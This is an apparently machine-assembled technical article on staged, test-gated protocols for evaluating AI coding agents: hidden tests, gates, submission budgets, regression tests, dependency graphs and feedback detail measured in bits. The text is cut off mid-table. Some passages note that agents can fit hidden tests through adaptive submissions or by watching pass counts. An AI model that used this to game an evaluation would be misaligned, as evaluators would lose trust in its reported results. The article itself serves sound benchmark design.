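# Staged, test-gated submission protocols for evaluating AI agents

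## What a staged, test-gated submission protocol is

A staged, test-gated submission protocol is a procedure for evaluating AI agents. The agent submits work several times during one run, and each submission is checked with tests the agent cannot read. If the results are good enough, the agent moves on to the next part of the task, which has its own hidden tests. An agent here means a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading and editing files, running commands, and using the output to choose what to do next. Nearly all existing examples concern coding agents, because a machine can check a program by running it.

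In the older, simpler pattern, the evaluator gives the agent one specification and grades its one answer once. A staged protocol lets the agent try again and presents a sequence of parts that unlock only as the agent gets through the earlier ones. The designer then has to decide how many tries to allow, what a failed try should reveal, and what a successful one should unlock.

### The parts

The harness is the software that runs the agent, receives its work, runs the tests and returns the results. Many papers also use the word for the scaffold around the model. For instance, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) calls the scaffold the harness and the evaluator's part the grader.

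A submission is a version of the work that the agent gives the harness to judge. The designer has to decide which action counts as submitting, since an agent may run its own program dozens of times and those runs shouldn't use up its attempts. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole code repositories from scratch, the agent submits by leaving an explicit marker file. An agent that exits without an error but leaves no marker has submitted nothing and scores zero. Cuadron and Gupta give the agent a submit tool instead.

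A hidden test is one whose content the agent cannot read when it submits. Keeping tests hidden takes some engineering, because they still have to run on the agent's code. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), where agents restore missing features in Unreal Engine projects, the tests are kept outside the agent's container. After the agent finishes, the harness adds them in a second container and overwrites any test directory the agent left behind.

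The harness then sends back a verdict on the submission, which may be a single pass/fail bit or a full test report. In one experiment in *BackendForge* (2026), agents could call a tool that ran the complete hidden test suite on their unfinished web service. The tool returned pass or fail and, for a failure, roughly which phase had failed (build, startup or tests).

A stage is one step of the protocol, with its own requirements and hidden tests. The gate is the condition a submission must meet to pass the stage, for example that every test must succeed. A hard gate keeps the next stage closed until the agent passes the current one. The release is whatever becomes available when the agent passes a stage.

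### The protocol as an algorithm

Take a date-parsing program as an example. The agent must write a command-line tool that reads a date in some everyday form and prints it as year-month-day, or prints an error if no such date exists. The task has four stages:

1. numeric dates, such as 2026-03-07;
2. dates with English month names, such as "7 March 2026";
3. relative dates, such as "next Friday", counted from a reference day that the user supplies;
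4. dates with clock times and time zones, where the day in Tokyo may differ from the day in London.

Each stage has 50 hidden tests, for a total of 200, and the agent can submit at most 12 times in the whole run. To advance, it must pass every test for the current stage and all earlier stages. The earlier tests serve as regression tests, which catch changes that break something that used to work. The verdict on each submission is only pass or fail. After a pass, the agent receives the text of the 50 tests it just passed and the requirements for the next stage.

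The harness has to keep track of three things: the current stage *s*, the number of submissions left *b*, and the set *R* of tests released so far. With *H(s)* for the hidden tests of stage *s*, the procedure is:

```
s = 1;  b = 12;  R = empty
send the requirements of stage 1

while s <= 4 and b > 0 and time remains and the agent has not quit:
    receive a submission
    b = b - 1
    run H(s) and R on a clean copy of the submission
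    if every test succeeds:
        send "pass"
        add H(s) to R, and let the agent read it
        s = s + 1
        if s <= 4: send the requirements of stage s
    else:
        send "fail"          (s and R do not change)

record the number of stages passed, s - 1
```

A run can therefore end in four ways: the agent clears the last stage, exhausts its budget, runs out of time, or gives up. In one *BackendForge* task, the agent gave up after the checking tool reported a ninth failure, submitting its work even though it had calls left.

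### One run, step by step

The run's state is (stage, submissions left, tests released), and it starts at (1, 12, 0). At that point, the agent has the requirements for numeric dates and any tests it has written for itself.

Submission 1 fails, and the state becomes (1, 11, 0). The agent learns only that at least one of the 50 tests failed, not how many failed or which dates caused the failures. It rereads the requirements, tries edge-case dates by hand, and finds that its program accepts 29 February 2100, although 2100 is not a leap year.

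Submission 2 corrects that mistake and passes: (2, 10, 50). The agent now has the requirements for month names and the text of 50 tests. It can run its rejected first version against those tests to see exactly where it went wrong, which the earlier one-bit result didn't show. It can also study the test-writer's habits, such as how strictly the tests compare error messages, which may help it guess what the next 50 tests look like.

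Submission 3 fails: (2, 9, 50). The agent learns more from this failure than from the first. It ran the 50 readable tests before submitting and they all passed, so the failure must come from the new tests, unless the tests behave differently in the harness's container. After some searching, the agent finds that the program accepts "Sep" but rejects "Sept".

Submission 4 passes, which gives (3, 8, 100). The agent has a program that passes 100 tests, all of which it can read, and it has just received the requirements for relative dates. It can only guess at the hidden tests of stage 3, and it has not seen the requirements of stage 4. If the time limit expires here, the run ends with two stages passed and eight submissions unused.

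### Three kinds of release

The word "release" covers three quite different arrangements, and the run above would have gone differently under each.

In the date example, a pass lets the agent read tests. No published agent benchmark seems to do this after every pass, though Cuadron and Gupta come close in a side experiment. They gave models one further request on code whose earlier parts had all passed, once with the tests for those parts in the repository and once without. For the two models with clean runs in both conditions, readable tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points. The old tests guarded against regressions, but they also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the next hidden tests depended on, so part of the gain is leakage.

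Passing a stage may instead reveal only the next requirements, while all tests stay secret. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works this way. Its 26 coding tasks run for 5 to 15 rounds, and the agent receives the next instruction only after its code passes the tests for every requirement still in force. In the date example, the agent would have reached stage 3 with three sets of requirements and no test text. It could not have examined its first failure in hindsight, and after submission 3 it could have ruled out a regression only with its own tests.

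Passing a gate may also change nothing for the agent. In *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), "release" means only that the evaluator starts scoring further tests, in files that the agent could read from the start. Such a gate structures the scoring but withholds nothing from the agent, so it cannot limit what the agent learns.

### Neighbouring designs

Many evaluations split their tests into a public and a private part. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions where entrants receive public feedback while they develop and a hidden test set decides the final ranking. The split is fixed, so a good public score doesn't give entrants access to any hidden tests. In the date example, by contrast, hidden tests become readable as the agent passes. Truong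 and colleagues recommend keeping test content private and making the design public, which also applies to staged protocols. An evaluator can publish the gate, the budget and the number of stages without revealing any tests.

Other benchmarks have stages but no gate between them. Cuadron and Gupta give an agent 20 successive requests on one codebase and grade each with hidden tests. They send the next request whatever the result, and don't tell the agent how it did. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with successive extensions of one software feature. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) scores every step of a 5-to-15-step task, even if an earlier step earned zero.

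Two further designs allow repeated tries and still move on after failure. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gives agents 80 short problems in a fixed order. Each problem has six hidden tests and allows at most three submissions. The agent learns only how many tests it passed, and the problem closes when a submission passes or the third one fails. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports failures to the agent and allows at most two corrective revisions per stage.

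| Design | Tries per stage | After a pass | After the last failed try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-parsing example | any number, 12 in all | next requirements and the text of the passed tests | the run ends |
| Shen and colleagues | one | next requirements | the run ends |
| Sharma and colleagues | up to three | next problem | next problem |
| Feng and colleagues | one, then up to two corrections | next requirements | next requirements |
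| Cuadron and Gupta | one | next request | next request |
| Zeng and colleagues | one | next step | next step |

Shen and colleagues use a hard gate but do not allow resubmission. Sharma and colleagues allow resubmission but do not use a hard gate, so each study provides evidence about only part of the full protocol.

Running several checks on a single submission differs from a staged protocol, even when the checks are called stages. *GameEngineBench* measures compilation as a stage before running the hidden tests. *Zero2Repo* scans for forbidden code before the tests and gives an agent that fails the scan one chance to correct its work, without feedback from the hidden tests. In both systems, the checks are ordered for grading, and the agent receives no test results in time to respond to them.

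### Why stage the tests

One reason to stage the tests is to limit how much an agent learns about them from the verdicts. An agent that chooses each submission based on earlier verdicts (an adaptive submission) may fit the tests instead of the requirements. If all 200 date tests were in one pool, the agent would learn something about the whole pool from each of the 12 verdicts. With stages, an agent that never gets past numeric dates can use all 12 submissions without learning anything about the other 150 tests.

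Staging also saves test runs. The four submissions in the example required 50, 50, 100 and 100 test executions, 300 in total, whereas running the full suite each time would have required 800. The saving hardly matters for a date parser, but it matters more in *GameEngineBench*, where grading means compiling a game project and playing through a full session. The agent's own work also costs money. Shen and colleagues count about 24.4 billion tokens over 3,657 logged multi-round runs, or about 6.7 million per run. A gate that ends a hopeless run early avoids part of that cost, though a generous submission budget can easily add it back.

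Gates also help locate failures, but designers disagree about whether a failed gate should end the run. Shen and colleagues stop at the first failed round because an agent that continues on broken code must both repair the old fault and meet the new request, and a later failure could come from either. This lets them measure where agents break down. Among the weakest agents, 57.4% of failures fell in the first fifth of the rounds, compared with 14.4% among the strongest. Cuadron and Gupta object that this design tests agents only on verified code, whereas an agent left alone will build on mistakes that nobody has noticed. In their runs, requests that started from a broken codebase failed about twice as often as those that started from a clean one, an effect that a hard gate would have hidden. The choice seems to depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. A gate is suited to measuring how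 far an agent gets when someone checks each step, but it is a poor guide to unattended work.

Finally, stages imitate the way real requirements arrive. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent up to 100 consecutive change requests on one server program and counts how many it gets through. In the tasks Feng and colleagues used, 85 of the 147 requirement groups that came after the opening request depended on information or discoveries that were not available earlier. They also ran the same tasks, with the same final tests, in three ways. Agents completed 40.3% when they received every requirement at the outset, 51.6% when the requirements came one after another, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. Some of the gain from 40.3% to 51.6% may come from the extra turns, since agents with the full specification had only one session.

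## What counts as a pass and what a pass opens

The gate in the date-parsing example is very strict. An agent that fails even one test, old or new, stays at its current stage. A designer can relax any part of this rule, but that changes what a run's result means.

### All of the tests or most of them

When every test must succeed, work that passes has no faults that the tests can detect, but a single obscure case can hold up a program that is otherwise correct. *MirrorCode* applies this rule, although it has no stages. The research institute Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation, and check its own version against visible tests as often as it likes. The final grading adds hidden tests, which make up 34% of the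 total on average. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's in every test.

One of the 25 programs is gotree, a tool for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers these versions near-perfect, but they don't meet its threshold for solving the task. A hard gate with the same threshold would have kept the agent from advancing until it found and fixed that one fault.

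The threshold also affects the overall score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers as reporting at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% for four more. A 99% threshold would raise the number of solved programs from 17 to 21. The choice of threshold might also explain why accounts of the largest programs disagree. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, but Clark quotes the developers as saying that models had successfully rebuilt large programs, including the configuration language pkl. Both accounts could be right if the developers counted near-perfect versions as successes.

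A much lower threshold would make the results less informative. According to The Decoder, failed attempts typically pass 90% or more of the tests. A 90% threshold would count most of them as passes and would hardly distinguish Claude Opus 4.7, which has a 56% solve rate, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has 32%.

If the designer does choose a percentage, the number of failures allowed depends on which tests the percentage covers. In the date example, a 98% threshold on each stage's 50 tests would allow one failure per stage. A 98% threshold on all tests so far would allow four failures out of 200 at the last stage. All four could be among the 50 new time-zone tests, so the agent could finish having passed only 46 of them.

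A 100% threshold becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows. Suppose a program handles 99.9% of possible inputs correctly and each test picks an input at random. The chance of passing all *n* tests is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 95% for 50 tests and 14% for 2,001. Real tests are less independent, because one fault often causes several failures, but adding tests still makes a perfect score less likely.

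A percentage can also be a poor measure of how close the agent came to passing. Wang and colleagues looked at 1,304 stages in which agents failed the tests of new behaviour. In 236 of them, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, usually because of a mismatch such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. The agent then scores zero, however much of its program works.

Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues count a stage as complete only when all its tests pass. A more tolerant designer could require every test of the main behaviour to pass but allow a few failures on tests of rare cases. This would have passed the gotree versions while still rejecting a program that, say, gets every leap year wrong.

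### What happens after a failure

Suppose the agent's date parser rejects "Sept" and so fails the month-name stage. With a hard gate, the agent must fix the fault before it can read the requirements for relative dates. Without one, the harness could send those requirements anyway, but the fault would stay in the program and could make a later test such as "the Friday after 7 Sept" fail even if the new code was correct. The harness could instead replace the agent's program with a reference solution that accepts "Sept" and let the agent continue from there.

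A hard gate lets the evaluator measure how many stages an agent can clear, and how many submissions each one takes, when every stage starts from code that has passed. How far runs get will depend on whether agents can repair rejected work. Feng and colleagues tested this with 12 models on 61 tasks from their FeatureLoop benchmark. Even with a description of each failure, agents fully corrected only 15.4% of the failed stages within the two revisions allowed. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent repaired an individual requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. The failure descriptions gave agents more information than the pass/fail verdict in the date example, so a hard gate that returns only pass or fail and allows few submissions would probably stop many runs early.

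Being able to make corrections helped some models far more than others. GPT-6 Astra completed 68.9% of the tasks without failure reports and 72.1% with them. Grok 4.6 rose from 37.7% to 63.9% and overtook three models that had been about ten percentage points ahead of it. Feng and colleagues ran each task only once per model and condition, so the new order among these four may be partly due to chance, but a 26-point gain is hard to explain by chance. Evaluators who allow resubmission measure something different from those who don't, and may rank models differently.

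Wang and colleagues instead let agents continue with their own faulty work. Their benchmark, FEATUREARC, has 73 tasks with 263 stages, reconstructed from the histories of 53 code repositories. In one task, the agent first adds a call that starts a run and returns its identifier, then a second call that uses the first and waits for the run to finish, and then support for file input. A fault in the first call can therefore affect the later stages.

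The agent works in one continuous session, with up to four hours per stage. At the end of each stage, the harness runs two sets of hidden tests, one for new behaviour and one for existing behaviour, and both must pass. The agent never learns the result, and its code stays as it is either way. After the last stage, separate tests check the whole feature on the final code.

Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% passed the final check. The strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed the first stage in 83.6% of runs and the final check in 49.3%. Agents did much worse on longer tasks, passing the final check in 44.4% of runs on two-stage tasks and 1.5% of runs on tasks with five or more stages.

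Because runs continued after failures, Wang and colleagues could measure how much an earlier fault matters. Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after a passed stage and in 22.6% after a failed one. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for differences in difficulty by comparing agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%), and it appeared for every agent separately. According to labels assigned by three language models, inherited faults played a part in 72.9% of failed later stages. The first author independently labelled a sample and agreed with the models in all 90 cases where a comparison was possible.

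In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of such a stage, the hidden tests of new behaviour passed only 24.5% of the time. The agent noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. A protocol that continues after a failure without giving a verdict therefore tests whether agents can check their own work as well as write it. A hard gate with a pass/fail verdict does part of this checking for them. It would also have lost few successes here, since only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage went on to pass the final check.

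Restarting from a reference solution removes inherited faults and lets every agent attempt every stage, so the evaluator can compare all the agents on the late stages. However, the agent has to understand code it didn't write, and the result no longer shows whether it can build on its own work. The reference solution may also give away names and conventions, much as released tests can. Restarting is perhaps most useful as a second condition, alongside runs in which agents keep their own code. According to Wang and colleagues, *EvoCode-Bench*, by Shen and colleagues, includes such a comparison. If an agent passes a stage much more often from reference code than from its own, the difference is an estimate of how much its earlier work is holding it back.

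### Keeping earlier tests in force

Feng and colleagues keep earlier tests in force, as the date example does, and add a check on whatever the repository could do before the task began. In their notation, *W* is the agent's current code and *i* is the stage:

```
C_i(W) = b(W) × P_i(W)
```

Here *b(W)* is 1 if the repository's original behaviour still works, and *P_i(W)* is 1 if the code meets every requirement introduced up to stage *i*. If either is 0, the product is 0 and the stage is incomplete.

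Testing only the newest stage can be misleading. In FEATUREARC, 273 runs passed the tests for the last stage, but 69 of them failed the check of the whole feature. Some of those runs had failed an earlier stage and never repaired it, which a hard gate would prevent. For a gated protocol, it matters more how often agents break something that has already passed. Three studies measured this in different ways.

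| Study | What the researchers counted | Share that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | runs that passed the tests of new behaviour at every stage, then failed the whole-feature version of those tests | 7.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | requirements that had passed and that the harness checked again at a later stage | 11.4% |
| Li and colleagues | previously satisfied requirements, for each of six agent programs | 0.24% to 7.11% |

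The figure from Wang and colleagues is the closest to what a hard gate would produce, because it covers only runs that passed the new tests at each stage. But it may include faults the stage tests never covered, since the final check used separate tests. The low end of the range from Li and colleagues comes from mini-swe-agent, a very simple agent program. It had little to break because it passed few tests, so its low figure isn't evidence of careful work.

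In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Code had a regression rate of 7.11% even though agents could read and run the tests throughout. The agents didn't know which tests the harness was counting at any moment, which may have contributed. Making old tests readable, as in the date example, doesn't guarantee that agents will keep passing them, so the harness has to rerun them itself.

Regression tests become a problem when requirements change. If a fifth stage required the date parser to print day-month-year, every earlier test would check for the wrong output. Li and colleagues avoid this by leaving out tasks in which later work intentionally replaces an earlier requirement. Shen and colleagues run only the tests for requirements still in force. This allows more realistic tasks, but somebody has to decide at every stage which tests to retire.

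### A line or a graph

The date example puts its four stages in a line. Yet relative dates don't depend on month names, so an agent that is stuck on "Sept" could reasonably work on "next Friday" in the meantime. A dependency graph makes this possible. It records which stages each stage needs and opens a stage once all of those have passed. In Li and colleagues' LOOPSBENCH, the open stages at time *t* are:

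```
R_t = { v in V \ C_t : u is in C_t for every (u, v) in E }
```

*V* is the set of all stages, *C_t* is the set of stages whose tests all pass at time *t*, and *E* contains a pair *(u, v)* whenever stage *v* depends on stage *u*. A stage is open if the agent hasn't passed it yet but has passed every stage it depends on.

Suppose the date parser's month-name and relative-date stages each require a pass only on numeric dates, while the time-zone stage requires passes on both numeric and relative dates. After passing numeric dates, the agent can attempt month names or relative dates. If it passes relative dates, it can attempt time zones even though month names still fail. If the stages had to be passed in a single fixed order, with month names second, the "Sept" fault would have blocked both relative dates and time zones.

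The graph also makes staging less effective at limiting what the agent can learn, because with two stages open the agent can direct its submissions at 100 unpassed tests instead of 50. The designer must also decide whether a submission is for one named stage or for all the open ones. And agents may pass through the stages in different orders, which makes them harder to compare partway through a run.

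LOOPSBENCH has 112 tasks, which Li and colleagues built from university programming assignments, sequences of changes to public repositories, and series of research papers that extend one another. Together the tasks contain more than 5,300 separately testable units, which serve as stages. The dependencies between units vary widely from task to task. One database assignment has 26 units in a single fixed order, while a data-structures task has five units with no dependencies. The largest task, from the ClickHouse database, has 817 units and 2,121 dependencies.

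Agents in LOOPSBENCH work in one container, and the harness copies their files at fixed intervals and tests the copies in another, so the agents don't make submissions. Because the graph affects only the scoring and agents can work on any unit at any time, the study provides little evidence of how they would behave if closed stages were hidden from them.

The best combination of model and agent program, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 25.0% of the tasks when an outer loop kept sending it back to unfinished work, and 17.0% without the loop. With the loop, it passed 53.1% of the individual tests, so the tasks it didn't finish still contained a lot of correct work. Completion also depended on the agent program, ranging for GPT-5.4 from 7.1% of tasks in mini-swe-agent to 18.8% in Codex.

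Leaving the order open tests planning as well as coding. Li and colleagues scored how closely the dependencies in each agent's recorded plan matched those in the graph, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Code scored 0.71 and mini-swe-agent 0.27. An evaluator interested only in coding may prefer to fix the order in advance. Feng and colleagues do this by turning a dependency graph they have drawn up into a sequence of stages that is the same for every agent.

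The dependency graph has to be accurate. If a dependency is missing, a stage opens before the agent has the code it needs, and an unnecessary dependency keeps a stage closed when the agent could already start it. Li and colleagues record a dependency only if there is clear evidence in the code, for example when two changes overlap in the same file or when one calls a function that the other introduced. They ignore files that almost every change touches. They acknowledge that this method misses some dependencies, such as those that run through configuration files or data formats.

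### Checking the tests before the first run

Strict gates increase the damage a faulty test can do. If one of the 50 month-name tests has the wrong expected answer, no correct program can get past stage 2. In an ordinary benchmark, the same fault would lose the agent one task or a fraction of its score, but here the agent also loses access to every later stage.

Feng and colleagues check their tests against a reference solution with one version per stage. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's version and pass on their own stage's version and every later one. For stage 2 of the date parser, the rule would sort candidate tests as follows.

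| Candidate test for stage 2 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Versions 3 and 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 March 2026" gives 2026-03-07 | fails | passes | pass | keep |
| "hello" gives an error | passes | passes | pass | reject: it tests nothing new |
| "Friday" gives the error "unknown month" | fails | passes | fail | reject: stage 3 makes "Friday" valid |

The third test would do the most damage in a staged protocol. It is correct at stage 2, so a designer who checked one stage at a time would accept it. But if it were kept as a regression test, it would make stage 3 impossible to pass.

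Li and colleagues use a somewhat weaker rule. All the tests for a unit must pass on the full reference solution, and none may pass on an empty workspace. At least one must also fail on a version that contains only the unit's prerequisites. A single failing test satisfies this last condition, so the others might check nothing that the unit adds.

Neither rule shows that the tests accept every correct program, because both rely on a single reference solution. A test might check for the exact wording of an error message that the requirements never mention. Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by separating the test author from the reference solution's author, so that both work from the specification. For selected tasks, they also run the tests on valid alternative solutions and deliberately faulty ones. People then review every task, and four models attempt it before final acceptance.

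Those trial runs seem worthwhile. Wang and colleagues had several models attempt 100 candidate tasks that had already gone through automated checks, and examined what went wrong. They removed seven tasks, five of them because the final tests required behaviour that the specification didn't mention. After further manual checks, 73 tasks remained.

### What the agent receives after a pass

The next stage may already be complete when the agent reaches it. If the agent added month names while still working on numeric dates, there is little point in asking for them. Feng and colleagues test for this before they send a request, and leave out any part that already works. In a protocol with a submission budget, the harness could run the next stage's tests on a submission that has just passed, and skip the stage if it passes those too. This would save the agent a submission, but the agent would also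 learn something about those tests without using a submission.

No published agent benchmark seems to let the agent read new tests after every pass. The nearest everyday example is CS 61A, an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students check their assignments with a program called OK. Some of its tests start locked, and students unlock each one by correctly predicting the output for an input that OK shows them. According to CS 61A's *Lab 0*, students see a successful result once they have written correct code and unlocked their tests.

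For the date parser, a student might see "29 February 2100" and have to answer that the program should print an error. The gate checks whether the student understands the requirement before the code runs. Agents could benefit from a similar check. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent had no earlier failure and its own tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of the 60 such cases they examined, the specification explicitly stated the result that the agent got wrong.

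The method would need careful adaptation for agents, because an agent can run its own program on the input and submit the output as its prediction. A correct prediction would then show only that the program passes that test. To check understanding separately, the harness would have to collect predictions before the agent writes the code. It would also have to limit the number of guesses, because each reply reveals information about a specific test.

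## How much each verdict tells the agent

When the date parser fails a stage, the agent receives only the word "fail". The harness could report more, since it has run every test and recorded every output. A more detailed verdict makes a fault easier to repair, but it also reveals more of the hidden tests.

### A scale of verdicts

Suppose the agent submits its month-name stage and three of the 50 new tests fail, all because the program rejects "Sept". The harness could reply in seven ways, from silence to the full text of the tests. The last column of the table gives the most each reply could reveal.

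| Verdict | What the agent would receive | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no reply | 0 bits |
| Pass/fail | "fail" | 1 bit |
| Phase of failure | "fail" and "tests", as opposed to "build" or "startup" | 2 bits |
| Number passed | "47 of 50" | 5.7 bits |
| Names of failed tests | three names, such as "test_short_month_3" | 50 bits, plus any hints in the names |
| A failing input | "7 Sept 2026", the program's error and the correct answer | the content of one test |
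| Full test text | all 50 inputs and correct answers | the content of every test |

The order is approximate. For instance, a failing input describes one test, while the list of names covers all the failures. Only the full text lets the agent run the tests itself, after which it needs no further verdicts on that stage.

### Measuring a verdict in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An expected answer carries less than that and a surprising one carries more. An outcome with probability *q* carries log2(1/*q*) bits, so if a submission passes with probability *p*, a pass/fail verdict carries on average:

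```
H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 - p) × log2(1/(1 - p))
```

A pass/fail verdict provides the most information on average, 1 bit, when the chance of passing, *p*, is 50%. When *p* is 10%, a pass provides 3.32 bits and a failure only 0.15, for an average of 0.47 bits. At 1% the average drops to 0.08 bits, so an agent that nearly always fails learns very little from each verdict.

The number of tests passed can take 51 values, from 0 to 50, so it carries at most log2(51), or about 5.7 bits. Separate results for each test allow 2^50 combinations, so they carry at most 50 bits. Real verdicts stay well below these limits because one fault usually causes several failures. If five possible faults decided all 50 results, there would be at most 32 combinations, and the complete list of results would carry at most 5 bits.

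By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets no verdict learns very little about the hidden result from its own final tests. In the FEATUREARC runs, where the harness withheld every result from the agents, Wang and colleagues found that agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. The hidden tests of new behaviour passed in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Knowing whether the agent's own tests passed at the end reduces the uncertainty about the hidden result from 1 bit to about 0.996 bits, whereas a hidden pass/fail verdict would have removed all of it. The agent's tests may still have been useful earlier in the stage, when they failed and prompted a repair.

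### Why more bits may help less

The harness could report that tests 12, 31 and 44 failed. This can carry up to 50 bits, but the agent cannot connect the numbers to anything its program does. A report that the input "7 Sept 2026" failed covers only one test, but it directs the agent to the fault. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly lists pass/fail as the most common kind of test feedback and treats crash reports from fuzzers, which are programs that run software on many generated inputs, as different in kind because they include a concrete failing input.

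A count also shows partial progress. If the month-name program has two faults and the agent repairs one, the count might rise from 44 to 47. A pass/fail verdict would still be "fail", and the agent could wrongly conclude from it that the repair was a mistake and undo it. But a count also makes it easier to work out what the tests require by changing one behaviour at a time and watching the number.

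In the *CodeARC* benchmark (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the agent must reconstruct a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs, without a description. It starts with 10 examples and can query the function up to 30 times with inputs it chooses. It can also submit two candidate programs. Software then searches for an input on which the candidate and the hidden function disagree, and returns that failing input with both outputs.

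In one case, the hidden function checked whether all the elements of a list were different. The model's candidate compared the elements pair by pair, which worked on the examples. The counterexample was a list with elements that Python can't put in a set. The hidden function raised an error on this list but the candidate didn't, so the model rewrote its program to use a set, and the new version was correct.

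The strongest of the 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 38.9% of the problems with its first submission and 56.1% within the full budget. At most one counterexample can have contributed to this gain, because each model had only two submissions, and part of the gain may have come from the further queries and the second attempt itself. Wei and colleagues also varied the number of submissions for four models and found that success rose with each increase. They didn't compare counterexamples with a bare "fail", so the study can't show how much the extra detail helped. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are out of date.

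How much a counterexample helps also depends on who receives it. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who received valid failing test cases had higher pass rates but didn't need fewer submissions afterwards. The researchers suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a counterexample efficiently. Natural-language feedback was associated with both higher completion and faster progress. Weaker agents might have the same difficulty as beginners, although the study does not provide direct evidence of this.

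### Experiments with little or no feedback

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of feedback on the same tasks. Agents wrote control software for a simulated microcontroller. In the easiest of the five tasks, the software must start a pump when a tank's level falls below 30, stop it above 80 and leave it unchanged in between. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor data are more than a second old. An agent's own tests can easily cover the two thresholds and miss the range between them.

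In the first condition, the agent had one submission and no tools to check its work. In the second, it could build, run and test its software as often as it liked, but still had only one submission and received no hidden results. The third and fourth conditions allowed resubmission within the one-hour limit. One returned only pass or fail, and the other returned details of the hidden failures. Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition, for a total of 15 runs per model in each condition.

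| Model | One blind submission | Self-checking only | Pass/fail, with resubmission | Detailed feedback, with resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, of 105 runs | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

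The rise from 39 to 48 passes can't be attributed to the pass/fail verdict alone, because agents that received it could also resubmit. The limit of one submission may not have held in the self-checking condition, since two of the small models averaged 6.6 and 12.7 hidden evaluations per run. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because both conditions allowed resubmission and differed only in what the verdict contained. Detailed feedback raised total passes from 48 to 56. Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, while both GPT models did slightly worse.

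These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, with 15 runs per model and condition, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 44 percentage points, or roughly seven runs. No model's change between the last two columns is that large, and the overall gain of eight runs could also be due to chance.

*SWE-Test* (2026) shows a larger effect. Its agents look for an input that makes a program run a particular branch of its code. With a verifier's feedback, agents reached the function containing the branch in 75.2% of trials, and 48.4% of those trials passed. Without feedback, the figures were 62.6% and 30.8%. Multiplying each pair gives overall success rates of about 36% with feedback and 19% without.

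In *BackendForge*, a sparse pass/fail verdict helped an agent meet a high standard on a few more tasks. Solving a task means passing every hidden test, of which there are about 140 per task on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 of the 56 tasks without the pass/fail tool and 7 with it, including the original 2. The tool also reported the phase of failure, but this probably added little, since an agent can usually find out for itself whether its service builds and starts.

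The run in which the agent gave up after nine failures, with calls left, shows the limits of such a verdict. From the ninth reply, the agent learned only that the service had failed somewhere in the tests. It had run out of ideas about where, so a larger submission budget would not have helped. If each attempt had a 10% chance of passing, nine failures would carry only about 1.4 bits in total.

### Naming the tests that failed

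Cuadron and Gupta ran the most direct comparison of a bare rejection with a more detailed verdict. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation in which the agent has the code from earlier requests but no memory of writing it. Without verdicts, the ten models tested completed an average of 51% of the chains.

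The researchers compared three versions of feedback on submissions that the agent had reported as finished but that failed the hidden tests. In the first, they told the agent that external verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the work. In the second, the message also named the failing tests. In the third, they repeated the first message after every failed repair. Two models received the feedback in the conversation where they had made the mistake, and two others received it in a new conversation.

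| Model | Conversation | Repaired after one bare "failed" | Repaired after one message naming the tests | Repaired after repeated bare messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | same | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight rounds |
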